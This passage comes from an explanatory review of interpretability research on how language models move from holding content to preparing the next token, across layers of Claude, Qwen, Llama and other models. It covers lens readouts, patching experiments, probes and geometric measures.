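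So the middle layers can carry content that is neither the input at that position nor the next token. The switch at the end is harder to interpret because it is a change in rank. If *orange* scores 6 and *edly* scores 2, and later layers raise *edly* to 10, *edly* ranks first even though *orange* still scores 6. The vector may still contain the citrus content in the motor layers, since the residual stream keeps whatever no layer cancels. The example shows that the next token comes to dominate the readout, but a ranking can't show that the other content is gone.

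### Four statistics and a similarity map

To find out whether this pattern is typical, the researchers computed four statistics at each depth over a large body of text.

| Statistic | Early layers | Workspace layers | Motor layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token accuracy | Near zero | Small rise at the start, then slow growth | Steep rise |
| Excess kurtosis of the token scores | Near zero | High | Falls |
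| Persistence across positions | Near chance | High | Falls back towards chance |
| Dimensionality of the lens vectors | Low | Much higher | Rises again, by less |

Next-token accuracy is the share of positions where one of the lens's top few tokens matches the model's top-ranked token. The researchers take the steep rise in this accuracy near the top of the network as the end of the workspace.

Kurtosis is also used to identify prediction and suppression neurons, but here it describes the scores that one readout gives to the whole vocabulary. Excess kurtosis is kurtosis minus 3, so a normal distribution has a value of zero. Early readouts have excess kurtosis near zero, so no small group of tokens stands out. The researchers take the rise in kurtosis about a third of the way through the layers as the start of the workspace.

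Persistence, or autocorrelation, measures how often the token that ranks first at one position also ranks first a few positions later, compared with the rate after shuffling the positions. The comparison corrects for tokens that rank first regardless of the text. A paragraph's topic can last for many tokens, but the next token usually changes at every step, so a readout that stays the same across positions is unlikely to reflect the next token. Persistence therefore comes closest of the four statistics to separating content from output.

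The fourth statistic describes the lens itself, and is the fraction of the residual stream's dimensions needed to capture a given share of the variance among the J-lens vectors. If all these vectors lay along a single line, every activation would produce either one fixed ranking of the vocabulary or its exact reverse. The vectors span few dimensions in the early layers, so the lens can distinguish little there, whatever the layers contain.

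The researchers also compared layers with centered kernel alignment, as Lad and colleagues had done, but applied it to the J-lens vectors. The score for two layers is high if tokens with similar lens vectors at one layer, such as *cat* and *dog*, also have similar vectors at the other. The layers form an early block covering about a third of the depth, a long middle block and a small late one. The researchers caution that the transition is more gradual in some models, which can have blocks within blocks, and that sampling only some layers makes the edges look sharper than they are.

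The results come from 25 evenly spaced layers, about 4.2 points apart on the 0-to-100 depth scale, so they can't distinguish a late boundary at layer 92 from one at layer 95. Layer 92 is the twenty-third sampled layer, and only two others, at about 96 and 100, lie above it, so the description of the motor region rests on very few measurements.

### A test of the early boundary without the lens

The early readouts may be noisy because the early layers hold no content that Claude could put into words, or because they hold such content in a form that the averaged Jacobian fails to read. The researchers leave both explanations open, but they did test whether anything else changes at the same depth.

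Global workspace theory predicts an abrupt change in activity when information enters the workspace. In the brain, a stimulus that reaches awareness sets off a sudden, self-amplifying burst of activity after about 250 milliseconds, called ignition, while a slightly weaker stimulus fades away. Right at the threshold, the same stimulus can trigger ignition on one trial and fade on the next. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop this version of the theory, discuss the Claude results in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), a collection of invited responses by them and their colleagues. In their first draft, they objected that ignition "remains to be fully demonstrated" and proposed showing a model images of varying contrast. The published paper on Claude includes a test of this kind, with ambiguous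 words instead of faint images.

The researchers took sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___" and filled the gap with a mixture of two country names. If e_A and e_B are the embeddings of the two names, the input was

(1 − α) e_B + α e_A

with α going from 0 to 1. They did this for 16 pairs of countries in 40 sentences and recorded the vector at the mixed token after every layer. They then measured where that vector lay between the two pure cases:

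share = (h_α − h_B) · (h_A − h_B) / |h_A − h_B|²

Here h_A and h_B are the vectors at the same layer for the unmixed names. The share is 0 for pure B and 1 for pure A. If h_B is (0, 0) and h_A is (10, 0), the vector (5, 3) has a share of 0.5 and (9, 1) has a share of 0.9. The formula uses neither W_U nor the J-lens.

In the early layers, the share rose roughly in proportion to α, so the vector stayed about as mixed as the input. From around layer 38, the share stayed close to 0 or 1 and jumped between them at a threshold α. So something about how Claude represents an ambiguous word changes near the depth where the lens statistics put the start of the workspace.

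The change is spread over many layers, starting well before layer 38 and finishing well after it. The researchers measured the width of the transition between countries, which is how much α must increase for the share to go from 10% to 90%. The width would be 0.8 if the layers passed the mixture on unchanged, and in Claude it fell steeply between layers 21 and 42. In individual trials at the most ambiguous mixture for each pair, most shares were near 0.5 in early layers. By about half the depth, the part of the vector along lens directions was near one country or the other on most trials, but the rest of the vector still had many intermediate cases. Both parts showed two clear clusters only by the middle of the workspace.

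Dehaene and Naccache updated their commentary to say that workspace content quickly becomes all-or-none in later layers. The test is weaker evidence that this effect is specific to the workspace, because Janiak and colleagues, whom the researchers cite, also found stable regions with sharp boundaries in the middle layers when they gradually varied a model's input. A stack of non-linear layers may tend to push mixed inputs towards familiar ones, whether or not the result is available for many uses.

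A second check uses the model's weights alone to measure how unevenly the next layer's attention heads respond to a given direction. A high score means that particular heads respond strongly to that direction while the others respond little. The directions along which MLP neurons write scored moderately above random directions at the start of the workspace, then fell back to the random level soon after. Because this check uses neither the lens nor any text, it is independent evidence that the network's organisation changes at the start of the workspace.

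The ambiguous-word test shows at which layer Claude resolves which country it has read, measured at the position of the country's name. The weight test shows at which layer attention heads begin to pick up certain directions. Both support a boundary between processing the input and holding content. Neither test examines the output, so they don't show how much of what follows that boundary is content and how much is preparation for the next token.

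### Why the late boundary is less secure

The end of the workspace has no equivalent of the ambiguous-word test. The main evidence for it is a set of lens statistics, several of which would have to change near the top of any model. As l approaches the layer where the Jacobian ends, J_l approaches the identity matrix, apart from a constant that normalisation removes. The J-lens then becomes the logit lens, which at the top of the stack is almost the model's own prediction, so next-token accuracy has to rise. Persistence also has to fall, because successive next tokens usually differ. The dimensionality of the lens vectors has to approach that of W_U, which is how the researchers explain the second rise in dimensionality.

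The depth and steepness of these changes are still findings. In Sonnet 4.5, most of the rise in accuracy comes in the last few layers, though it could have been spread evenly from layer 38 to the top. The fall in kurtosis doesn't follow as obviously from the construction, but its meaning is unclear, because a readout that is settling on one next token could just as well become more sharply peaked.

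The researchers acknowledge that the late boundary is "somewhat post-hoc" and lacks a principled definition. Next-token predictions also sometimes appear in the readout at intermediate layers, and the researchers think a better definition of the workspace could separate it more cleanly from these predictions.

The researchers do use a working definition for smaller units, the features found by a sparse autoencoder, which breaks each activation into a few directions from a large learned dictionary. They class a feature as motor if the actual next token is among its ten strongest lens tokens in more than 10% of the places where the feature is most active. By contrast, one of their workspace features, for numerical limits, activates on phrases such as "strictly positive", where the model isn't about to say *limit*. The criterion tests how often the next token can be read from the feature through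 the lens, and the 10% threshold is a choice. A feature that often activates just before its own word could meet the criterion and still supply content for later reasoning.

Three philosophers and cognitive scientists from Eleos AI Research, together with Derek Shiller of Rethink Priorities, raise a related difficulty in the collection by Dehaene and colleagues. They distinguish the J-space, the content that J-lens vectors can describe, from a hypothetical "W-space", the model's true workspace. The two probably differ, because the J-lens has a vector for every token, including punctuation and word fragments, but none for a concept that takes several tokens to name. If the W-space exists, its content could fade out at a different depth from J-space content.

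They also separate the claim that Claude has a privileged set of representations from the stronger claim that these form a unified stream with shared mechanisms. They find the evidence strong for the first claim and suggestive but incomplete for the second. The distinction affects what a boundary could mean. A unified stream might well end at one depth, but without one, each representation could turn into output preparation at a different depth.

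The researchers end the Jacobian before the last block, so the default lens leaves out the effects of the only block whose writes, by the architecture's design, can affect only the current output. They suggest that this block may be heavily specialised for calibrating next-token predictions and hold less meaning than the others. They offer this as a possible reason for noisy readouts and don't test it, though it fits the entropy and token frequency neurons that Stolfo and colleagues found in the last layers of smaller models.

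One experiment tested the upper layers without using lens directions. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.5 the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", which requires it to compute 21, then 42, then 49. To change each number, they took the average activation over prompts where that step had some other value, subtracted the average over prompts where it had its true value, and added the difference at one layer. Changing the 21 at around layer 71 flipped the answer, but changing it at much earlier or later layers had no effect. Changing the 42 worked at around layer 79, and changing the 49 worked only in the last few layers. The three numbers reached the top of the J-lens ranking in the same order and at similar depths.

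This result supports the idea that the last few layers have a different role, since the model works with the answer itself only in those layers. It also shows that content computation can continue as late as layer 79, where the model was still using the 42 to compute the answer. It could not yet have been preparing the token for 49 specifically, although it could already have been preparing to produce a number. The experiment covers one arithmetic prompt, and an easier question might leave many more layers between finding the answer and producing it.

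### Output preparation inside the workspace

Other results in the same paper suggest that output preparation begins before the motor layers. The clearest comes from an experiment modelled on a test that Dehaene and Naccache recommended, in which people must either produce a word they have in mind or deliberately avoid it. The researchers gave Claude sentences that imply a concept without naming it, such as one about croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower, then asked it to name either the implied country or a different one. For the 63 items that Claude handled well in both versions, they removed the J-lens vector for the implied concept from either the early workspace (layers 38 to 54) or the late workspace (layers 75 to 92).

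Removing the *France* vector from the late workspace made Claude less likely to say *France*, whether it was supposed to say the word or avoid it. Removing the vector from the early workspace barely affected naming, but made Claude about five times as likely to say *France* when it was supposed to avoid it. An equally large change that removed the vector of another concept from the same category had a smaller effect. Claude evidently uses the early representation of *France* to work out what not to say, while the late representation makes it more likely to say the word.

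The researchers interpret the late representation as an intention to output the word. If so, part of the region they label workspace already affects the probability of the coming token, and output preparation starts before layer 92. The experiment doesn't show how many layers earlier, because the intervention covered the whole band from 75 to 92 and its upper end may account for most of the effect. The result is also partly expected, because in late layers the J-lens vector for *France* lies close to the row for *France* in W_U, so removing it lowers the word's logit almost directly. The effect on avoidance is more informative, because removing a word's vector made the word more likely, whereas a simple loss of output would make it less likely.

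The model's weights point to a similar division within the workspace. The researchers compared the directions that MLP neurons read from and write to with features that the lens describes well or badly. Neurons read most strongly from the well-described features in the early workspace, where these were the closest match for up to 42% of neurons, compared with 6% for the worst-described group. Writing to the well-described features peaked in the late workspace. The researchers suggest that many components read from the workspace as soon as it forms, and that writing is most common later, when the model is preparing its response.

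Some attention heads in the workspace layers copy J-lens vectors to other positions. The researchers selected the 1% of heads that did this most strongly and faithfully, most of which were in the first half of the workspace layers. Switching these heads off changed Claude's top next-token prediction at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for randomly chosen heads in the same layers. But when Claude had to report a concept that the researchers had inserted while it was reading the prompt, switching the heads off reduced its success rate from 54% to 9%. These heads evidently matter more for making content available later than for predicting the next token.

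Later positions depend on content in the first half of the workspace, so that content fails the dedication criterion. Content in the second half may be closer to meeting it, but the search doesn't establish that. The search looks for strong individual heads, which would favour early workspace layers, because the lens vectors span fewer dimensions there and a single head can more easily copy a large share of them. The search also left out the motor layers, so it can't show that copying stops at layer 92.

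Planned words also complicate the division. Given the line "The soldier marched into the night," Claude's readout at the start of the next line contained *fight*, the rhyme it used several words later. Replacing *fight* with *light* changed the ending from "coming fight" to "morning light", so the plan affected the word before the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself. *Fight* is a future output, but at the start of the line it acts as content that influences the choice of other words. A decoder that includes effects on later tokens will find such plans long before the model prepares to produce the planned word.

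### Replication in open models

Anthropic released code for the lens and, with the interpretability platform Neuronpedia, an interactive version for open models. Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, had early access to the paper and tried to reproduce it with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia. His review appears in Dehaene and colleagues' collection. The team used Qwen 3.6 27B, which has 64 layers, and computed the lens from 25 prompts of 128 tokens. They also ended the Jacobian at the second-to-last layer.

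Nanda finds the evidence convincing that models have some kind of working memory for intermediate results, and says that the core claims replicated. He is less convinced by the details of its structure, including the division into layers. He suspects that some of that evidence has other explanations or won't generalise between models. The similarity map for Qwen supports this caution, because its blocks are less clean than Claude's. Nanda sees four or five bands in it, two or three of which overlap to make up the workspace. Someone starting from the Qwen map might not have divided the layers into three regions.

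Swapping J-lens vectors had a weak but positive effect on what Qwen reported, and instructions to think about a concept had a moderate effect on the readout. Tests on intermediate concepts in multilingual prompts worked well, but those on rhyme planning and arithmetic failed. Nanda says that experimental error or a less capable model could explain the failures.

The two-step factual questions matter most for separating content from output. In Claude, swapping an unspoken intermediate concept took effect earlier than swapping the answer, which suggests that the two belong to different stages. In Qwen, swapping the answer worked better throughout, although swapping the intermediate had at first seemed to work. Nanda attributes this to the questions being too easy and relying on pairs such as France and Paris, whose directions may differ by little more than a general "capital city" direction.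 Swapping *France* would then partly swap *Paris* as well. Until someone repeats the test with pairs that lack this relationship, the Qwen results don't confirm that the intermediate concept has its own stage before the answer.

Qwen provides a new example of content that isn't the next token. Its vocabulary includes single tokens for Chinese phrases such as "what does it mean". These appeared in the readout after ambiguous text, such as at the line break after "the drummer boy marched in line,", which could be prose or verse. Words for *song* or *poem* appeared soon after. When the team pushed the activations away from the Chinese phrases, Qwen more often missed puns and failed to continue rhymes. The team calls these results preliminary because they come from two hand-picked prompts for each type of task, and pushing activations can also damage a model in other ways.

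## Evidence on content and output that does not decode into words

Some experiments do not use the unembedding, which lens readouts and counts of prediction neurons depend on. They copy a state from one prompt into another and record how the model's answer changes, or measure how the vectors for many texts are arranged. Translation is useful here because it separates a concept from the word for it, as with *flower* and *fleur*, which mean the same thing but are different tokens.

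### An English word before the Chinese one

Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, asked whether Llama 2 models pass through English when they work in another language. English makes up 89.7% of these models' training text, and Chinese 0.13%. In the first of three tasks, translation, the prompt gives four words with their Chinese translations and then a fifth word for the model to translate. In the repetition task the model copies a Chinese word, and in the cloze task it supplies the word that fits a short description. The researchers chose 139 Chinese words that are single tokens and have single-token English translations, so a next-token distribution gives the probability of each version.

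At the last token of the translation and cloze prompts, neither the English nor the Chinese word had noticeable probability in the first half of the layers. The probability of the English word then rose sharply around the middle and fell again, while that of the Chinese word grew slowly and overtook it in the last few layers. This happened in all three model sizes, with 32, 40 and 80 layers. In the repetition task, the probabilities of the two words rose together. Wendler and colleagues suspect that the detour through English is weaker where the vocabulary has a token for the whole word.

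These probabilities come from the logit lens, so they don't show that Llama 2 translates into English first. A vector that represents flowers in general would also give *flower* the highest probability if the English word's row of W_U were the closest to that vector. Wendler and colleagues favour this explanation. They avoided the tuned lens because training it to match the final Chinese output would have hidden the English stage.

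They also measured how much of a vector bears on the token scores at all, which they call token energy:

E² = (average squared cosine between h and the rows of W_U) / (average squared cosine between pairs of rows)

An average row of W_U scores 1. In the three-token model used earlier, the vector (5, 0, 0) has an E² of 1.08. Adding 5 along the third dimension, which no token uses, halves E² to 0.54. In the 80-layer model, E stayed near 0.2 until layer 70, then rose to about 0.3 just as the Chinese word became dominant.

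From these results, Wendler and colleagues propose three phases. Up to layer 40, the model works in an "input space" and builds better features for the current token. From layer 41 to layer 70, it works in a "concept space" that is closer to English than to other languages. In the last ten layers, it moves into an "output space", where it turns the concept into a word in the right language and discards whatever isn't needed to predict the next token.

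On this account, output preparation takes up the last eighth of the layers. However, token energy also depends on W_U, so it isn't an independent check on the lens. A value of 0.3 is still far below that of an average token row, so the late vectors could hold a lot of other content. The measurement does not establish that the model discards this content.

### Patching the language and the concept separately

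Patching does not rely on a decoder, because the evidence is the model's own answer. In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) ran the 32-layer Llama 2 7B on pairs of translation prompts that shared only a template. One prompt might ask for the Italian translation of the German word for *book*, and the other for the Chinese translation of the French word for *lemon*. They copied the vector at the last token of the first prompt into the same place in the second, one layer at a time, and let the remaining layers run. The table gives the typical result over 200 such pairs.

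| Layer where the vector was copied | Answer to the second prompt | What the copied vector changed |
|---|---|---|
| 0–11 | *lemon* in Chinese | Nothing |
| 12–16 | *lemon* in Italian | The language |
| 17–31 | *book* in Italian | The language and the concept |

The output language therefore reaches the answer position a few layers before the concept does. Up to layer 11, that position seems to hold nothing specific to the translation. When Dumas and colleagues copied vectors from prompts that paired random words in random languages, accuracy did not fall as long as they copied within those layers.

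This order is hard to reconcile with any account in which a model finishes computing content before it starts preparing output. "Answer in Italian" constrains the form of the next token, like the earlier state that encodes "one lower-case word goes here". If it counts as output preparation, output preparation begins at layer 12, before the answer position has received the concept to translate. But the instruction could also count as content about the task, since the model would need it again to produce the rest of the word. The experiment doesn't test whether the model reuses it.

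It also doesn't show where the concept becomes a word. From layer 17 on, the copied vector makes the model output *libro*, Italian for *book*, but it would do so whether it held the concept and the language separately or already held the token for *libro*. The conversion could therefore happen anywhere in the last fifteen layers.

A second experiment tested whether the concept is tied to a language at all. Suppose the vector at the word to be translated is a sum of a concept part and a language part, z = z_concept + z_language. Averaging the vectors for the same concept in several languages then gives

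average of z = z_concept + average of z_language

and the concept survives. If each language had its own entangled version of the concept, the average would be a mixture that the model couldn't readily translate.

Dumas and colleagues patched the model's activations at the last token of the word to be translated, at a given layer and every layer above it. When the patch came from a single prompt and began at layer 15 or earlier, the model gave that prompt's concept in Chinese. Using an average over five prompts that differed in both input and output language raised the probability of the correct Chinese word. Averaging over five prompts with the same language pair but different example words did not help, so the gain doesn't come simply from smoothing out differences between prompts. The improvement also appeared in Llama 2 70B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen 1.5 7B and Aya 23 8B, which was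 built to be multilingual.

They then put the averaged vectors into a prompt that asks for a definition. Llama 2 7B's definitions were at least as close to the dictionary's as those it wrote when asked normally. This is good evidence that the state represents content, because the same state supports both a Chinese translation and a definition. The next token at the patched position is only a closing quotation mark, so predicting that token can't explain the state's content.

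The words were all simple, picturable nouns. Dumas and colleagues note that they did not test concepts specific to one language, such as the German *Waldeinsamkeit*, the feeling of being alone in the woods. The experiment also provides little evidence about the answer position, where the model has to choose a word.

Language and concept don't always emerge in the same order either. *Separating Tongue from Thought* found less of a gap between the two in Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen 1.5. *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?* (2024) patched models as they recalled facts in ten languages. In models with Llama's general design, the relation, such as "capital of", reached the last token before the language did.

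### Features shared across languages and vocabularies

Later work on multilingual models finds a similar middle region, though not always with independent tools. *Paths Not Taken* (2025) applied the logit lens to the 28-layer Llama-3.2-3B on factual questions in many languages. When the model answered correctly, the English answer began to rise in the rankings first, from about layer 10. This is the same kind of evidence as the English *flower*, so the same doubt applies.

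*Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) uses patching instead, at the last token of Gemma 3 4B. Some of its prompt pairs share a target language, so any prompt-specific effect of the patch must come from the content. For these pairs, the effects of patching from a matching prompt and from a shuffled one began to differ at layer 17. As in Llama 2, prompt-specific content took effect at the answer position only after many layers.

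*Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) studies reasoning rather than single words. Models solve the same maths problems in six languages, and sparse autoencoders break their internal states into features. One autoencoder is trained only to reconstruct the states. Another is also rewarded for producing similar features for the same problem in different languages, so its training could create some of the overlap it finds. Patching checks this by testing whether the model can use a feature from one language in place of the same feature from another. The paper finds that shared features are interchangeable in some places but not others.

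The depth at which languages align best also varies between the models in that paper. In multilingual models that *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) reviews, the correlation between languages rose until about three quarters of the depth and then declined. This would suggest that the models return to a particular language after the midpoint, but the correlation can also fall because a model adds language-specific information while keeping the shared content.

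Content can also be independent of particular words within a single language. In *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) created sequences that follow the same pattern with different words, such as "cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil", which are both ABBA. They trained a classifier on one set of words to recognise the pattern from what each layer writes to the residual stream, then tested it on a set with no words in common. Accuracy was highest in the middle layers, where the identity of the visible token was also harder to recover.

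A classifier that works on words it wasn't trained on can't be relying on the words themselves, so this is a cleaner test of abstract content than most probes. But Zhang and colleagues probed only what each layer adds to the residual stream, and the full stream may still carry the token's identity from earlier layers.

### Word meaning peaks in the middle

Lad and colleagues' four-stage hypothesis rests partly on probes for word meaning. A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's internal states to predict some property of the text. These probes use the Word-in-Context task, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. *Bank*, for example, has different meanings in "the river bank" and "the robbed bank". Lad and colleagues trained a separate linear probe for each layer on the vectors at that word.

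Accuracy rose through the early layers, peaked in the middle and then fell. The entropy of the logit-lens readout was still high at the peak. Lad and colleagues conclude that the middle layers hold features of meaning that the model has not yet used for prediction, and they place the change to prediction around the midpoint.

The probe supports the first half of that conclusion better than the second. Like any trained decoder, it can find information that the model never uses. High entropy doesn't show that the features are unused, because the model may already be using them to build other content or in a form that W_U doesn't read.

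The fall in accuracy is just as hard to interpret. A linear probe can read only properties that lie along a direction, so accuracy may fall because later layers encode the meaning in another form. Suppose one entry of a vector is c, which is +1 for one meaning of *bank* and −1 for the other. A second entry is w, which is +1 or −1 independently of c. A linear probe recovers c every time. If a later layer changes the first entry to c × w, the best linear probe is right only 75% of the time, even though c can still be recovered by multiplying the two entries.

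There is a mathematical reason to expect that information is recoded rather than lost. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) argues that different prompts lead to different hidden states. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) notes that the conditions for this result hold for GPT-2, so the last-layer vectors for a text match only one possible input. In principle, the last layer therefore still contains the whole text, including what is needed to work out what *bank* means. In practice, the difference between two states may be too small or too tangled for any later computation to use. A falling probe score shows that the meaning has become harder for a simple probe to read. The fall may well coincide with output preparation, but it doesn't show that output preparation has replaced the meaning.

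### A peak in the number of dimensions

A sheet of paper crumpled into a ball takes up three dimensions, but two numbers are enough to locate any point on it, so its intrinsic dimension is 2. In *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) estimated the intrinsic dimension of the vectors at each layer of five models, each with 32 layers and about 7 to 8 billion parameters. The method needs no labels, probe or W_U, much like the comparisons of layer similarity in the work on layer deletion.

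The estimate comes from distances between neighbouring points. In a space of dimension d, the number of points within a distance r of a given point grows in proportion to r^d. Doubling the number of neighbours therefore multiplies the distance by about

2^(1/d)

The distance doubles on a line, grows by a factor of 1.41 on a flat sheet, and grows by a factor of only 1.07 in ten dimensions. Measuring this ratio for many points lets us solve for the intrinsic dimension, d.

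Cheng and colleagues took random 20-token sequences from books, Wikipedia and web text and used the vector at the last token of each. These vectors have 4,096 entries, but their intrinsic dimension is only in the tens. The intrinsic dimension rose to a peak that began at about layer 6 or 7 and was mostly over by layer 20, except in OPT-6.7B, where it lasted from about layer 17 to layer 23. The peak evidently depends on the model interpreting the text, because it largely disappeared when they shuffled the words and was absent in an untrained model.

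To find out what changes at the peak, they trained small non-linear probes on the same models. Sentence length became harder to recover at about the depth where the peak starts. Accuracy on tests of grammar and meaning, such as whether a sentence contains a word that doesn't fit, reached or neared its maximum during the peak, then in most cases stayed roughly constant through the last layer. The accuracy of linear classifiers for sentiment and toxic language followed the same pattern.

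The late decline seen for word meaning doesn't occur for all content. Part of the difference may come from the probes, since a non-linear probe can decode some recoded content that a linear one can't. But the sentiment and toxicity classifiers were linear, so probe type can't explain all of it. At least some content remains easy to decode while the late layers prepare the output.

Cheng and colleagues interpret the peak as the first full analysis of the input, which later layers use to refine the prediction. Models whose peak started earlier also predicted text better, with a rank correlation of 0.65 between the onset of the peak and the average surprise at the next token. Cheng and colleagues suggest this is because an early analysis leaves more layers for refinement. However, the comparison covered only five models and three collections of text, and other differences between the models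 could produce the same correlation.

This gives a fairly clear boundary for the end of input analysis, but not for the start of output preparation. The similarity between each layer's arrangement of texts and the last layer's had no clear relation to the peak. A probe for whether a particular word occurs in the input became less accurate in the early layers and recovered after the peak. The researchers suggest that the model encodes specific words again as it prepares its prediction. But the probe tests for words that have already appeared, so it might recover because one of them is a candidate for the next word, or because later attention heads retrieve them for some other reason.

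Zhang and colleagues found the opposite profile in Qwen3 models, where intrinsic dimension falls in the middle layers. They took their vectors from successive steps of written solutions to maths problems, whereas Cheng and colleagues used thousands of unrelated texts. Vectors from solutions to similar problems may well share a compact structure that vectors from random texts don't have. A peak or valley in dimension therefore can't serve as a general marker of a stage without a description of the texts used.

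### Middle layers are more useful for other tasks

If the last layers specialise in predicting the next token, their vectors should be less useful for other tasks. Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Layer by Layer* by using the vectors from each layer as an embedding, or summary, of a text. They scored the embeddings on 32 tasks from a standard benchmark, including classifying texts, grouping similar ones and ranking search results. In nearly every task, some middle layer did better than the last. The average gain ranged from 2 to 16%, and the best layer was often near the middle of the network.

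This seems to conflict with the results for the sentiment and toxicity classifiers, which did as well at the top as in the middle. A likely reason is that a trained classifier can use one informative direction and ignore the rest, while grouping and ranking depend on distances, which every direction affects. Suppose two texts on different topics differ by 1 along a topic direction. If a late layer also moves them 10 apart along directions for their next words, topic contributes almost nothing to the distance between them, but a classifier that uses only the topic direction is unaffected. In that case, the content is still present, but output-related activity dominates the vector.

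Skean and colleagues also measured how varied the token vectors are within one prompt. Z is the matrix of those vectors, with one row per token. The eigenvalues λ_i of ZZᵀ measure the variation along each independent direction, and each direction's share of the total is p_i = λ_i / Σ_j λ_j. The prompt entropy is the entropy H(p) of these shares.

Prompt entropy measures how varied the token vectors within a text are. It is 0 for four identical vectors and ln 4, or 1.39, for four equally long vectors at right angles to one another. In Pythia, prompt entropy dropped markedly in the middle layers. This is compatible with the high intrinsic dimension that Cheng and colleagues found in the middle of another Pythia model, because intrinsic dimension compares different texts rather than tokens within one text. If every token in a passage about Mars takes on something of the topic, the tokens grow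 more alike, while passages on different topics can still spread out.

Image models offer a way to check whether next-token prediction causes the valley in entropy and the mid-depth peak in accuracy. Four of the five that Skean and colleagues examined don't predict image patches in sequence, and their accuracy kept rising to the last layer. The fifth, AIM, predicts the next patch much as a language model predicts the next token, and it had both the valley and the peak.

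Skean and colleagues conclude that this form of training drives the pattern. BERT complicates that explanation. It is trained to fill in missing words using the text on both sides, and its middle layers also beat its last one, though its prompt entropy stays high throughout. Having to produce a specific word might matter more than producing words in order. In either case, the results fit a gradual specialisation towards the output somewhere after the middle layers. They don't show which layer it begins at, because the best layer for embeddings could already contain some output preparation, and lower scores in later layers could reflect other changes in the vectors.

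### A shift from context to prediction

The geometric measures above describe vectors without changing them, as does much of the analysis of how Claude represents mixed country names. In *Depth-Wise Emergence of Prediction-Centric Geometry in Large Language Models*, Haim and McNamee (2026) combine geometric measures with interventions on three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. They gave the models 144 calendar questions, such as which month is one month from March.

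For each layer, they compared two ways of changing the answer. The first acts on the input. It adds the average vector for *May* minus the average vector for *March* to the vector at the token *March*, which should change the answer from April to June. The second acts on the prediction. It takes the average last-token vector over questions that the model answers with *June*, subtracts the average over those it answers with *April*, and adds the difference at the last token. In both cases the effect is the change in

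(logit of the new answer) − (logit of the old answer)

measured at the model's real output. Changing the input worked best in roughly the first two thirds of the layers, and changing the prediction worked best in the last third. Changing the number of months instead of the starting month gave the same early effect.

Haim and McNamee describe this as a sharp transition from processing context to forming predictions. But the two interventions act at different positions, so the transition may partly reflect information moving between those positions. Csordás and colleagues' arithmetic test and the translation experiments both showed such a transfer at about mid-depth, and the model may still have to compute the answer at the last token afterward. The small effect of changing the last token in early layers is also unsurprising, because that position may not yet contain anything about the question.

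The second part of the paper avoids this problem by using vectors from ordinary Wikipedia text. It tests whether positions with similar vectors also have similar next-token distributions, and compares two measures of vector similarity. Euclidean distance depends on the vectors' lengths and directions, while the angle between them depends only on direction.

The toy model shows why it matters whether vectors are compared by distance or by angle. The vectors (3, 4) and (6, 8) are 5 apart but point the same way, so after normalisation they give identical predictions, with *Mars* ranked first. The vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) are only 1.41 apart, but they differ by an angle of 16°, and the top prediction for (4, 3) is *red*.

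At each layer, Haim and McNamee correlated the angle and the Euclidean distance between pairs of vectors with a symmetric form of the KL divergence between the model's final predictions. When the vectors came from different tokens, the angle did not correlate with this divergence in early layers, but it had a clear positive correlation from about the depth where the prediction-based intervention began to work. Euclidean distance had no stable correlation at any depth. On the calendar questions, changing only the direction of the last-token vector in late layers altered the answer, while changing only its length had no effect at any layer.

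The final normalisation removes the vector's length before W_U is applied, so some of this must be true at the top of the stack. The depth at which the relation begins, about two thirds of the way up, is more informative. It is later than the midpoint proposed by Lad and colleagues and earlier than the motor layers in Claude. Among these geometric measures, only this estimate ties the arrangement of the vectors directly to the model's predictions.

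The transition is less sharp for some inputs, however. When every vector came from a full stop at the end of a sentence, the correlation with the predictions rose gradually with depth, for both distance and angle. Differences between tokens may hide an earlier relation in the mixed sample, so the apparent onset may depend partly on which positions the researchers compare. The interventions also cover only one type of question, which takes a single step to answer. The multi-step arithmetic experiment on Claude suggests that the same late layers can both work out content and form a prediction.

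## Whether the boundary stays at one depth across tokens, tasks and architectures

Haim and McNamee found a sharp transition for mixed text but a gradual one at full stops, so the depth at which output preparation seems to begin can depend on which tokens a researcher looks at. A statement such as "output preparation begins at layer 20" may be true only on average, and individual tokens can differ widely from that average. Oskin's average of layer 9.2, for example, includes the 39% of positions that settled only in the last of 12 layers, so the others must have settled at about layer 7 or 8 on average.

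### Common words settle earlier than rare ones

Gupta and colleagues grouped models' predicted tokens on Wikipedia text by part of speech, then used the tuned lens to find the earliest layer at which each token ranked first. They did the same for correct answers to factual questions. Both models in the table have 32 layers.

| Predicted token | Pythia-6.9B | Llama3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Determiner, such as *the* | about layer 5 | about layer 5 |
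| Noun, verb or adjective | about layer 20 | about layer 20 |
| Fact that takes one token | about layer 15 | about layer 20 |
| First token of a longer fact | about layer 25 | about layer 25 |

In a text with equal numbers of determiners and content words, the average would be about layer 12 or 13, which is typical of neither group.

The early figure for determiners may partly reflect the tuned lens's default guess of a very common token in the lowest layers. Suppose the readout after layer 1 ranks *the* first at 100 positions, and *the* is the final prediction at 20 of them. All 20 count as settled at layer 1, even if nothing in their states distinguishes them from the other 80. Gupta and colleagues found the same order when they recorded the last time each token crossed into the top rank, but this measure has the same problem because a correct default guess need not change in later layers.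 A better test would compare how often the readout ranks *the* first where *the* is the final prediction with how often it does so elsewhere.

They also ran an early-exit test, in which the model stops at an intermediate layer and outputs the top-ranked token there. At layer 10, that token was almost twice as likely to match the final prediction when the final prediction was a function word or punctuation mark as when it was a content word. This is useful for saving computation, because a token that matches the final prediction can be output early however the model arrived at it. But the test also uses the tuned lens to decode the intermediate layers, so it isn't independent evidence that the model chooses common words earlier.

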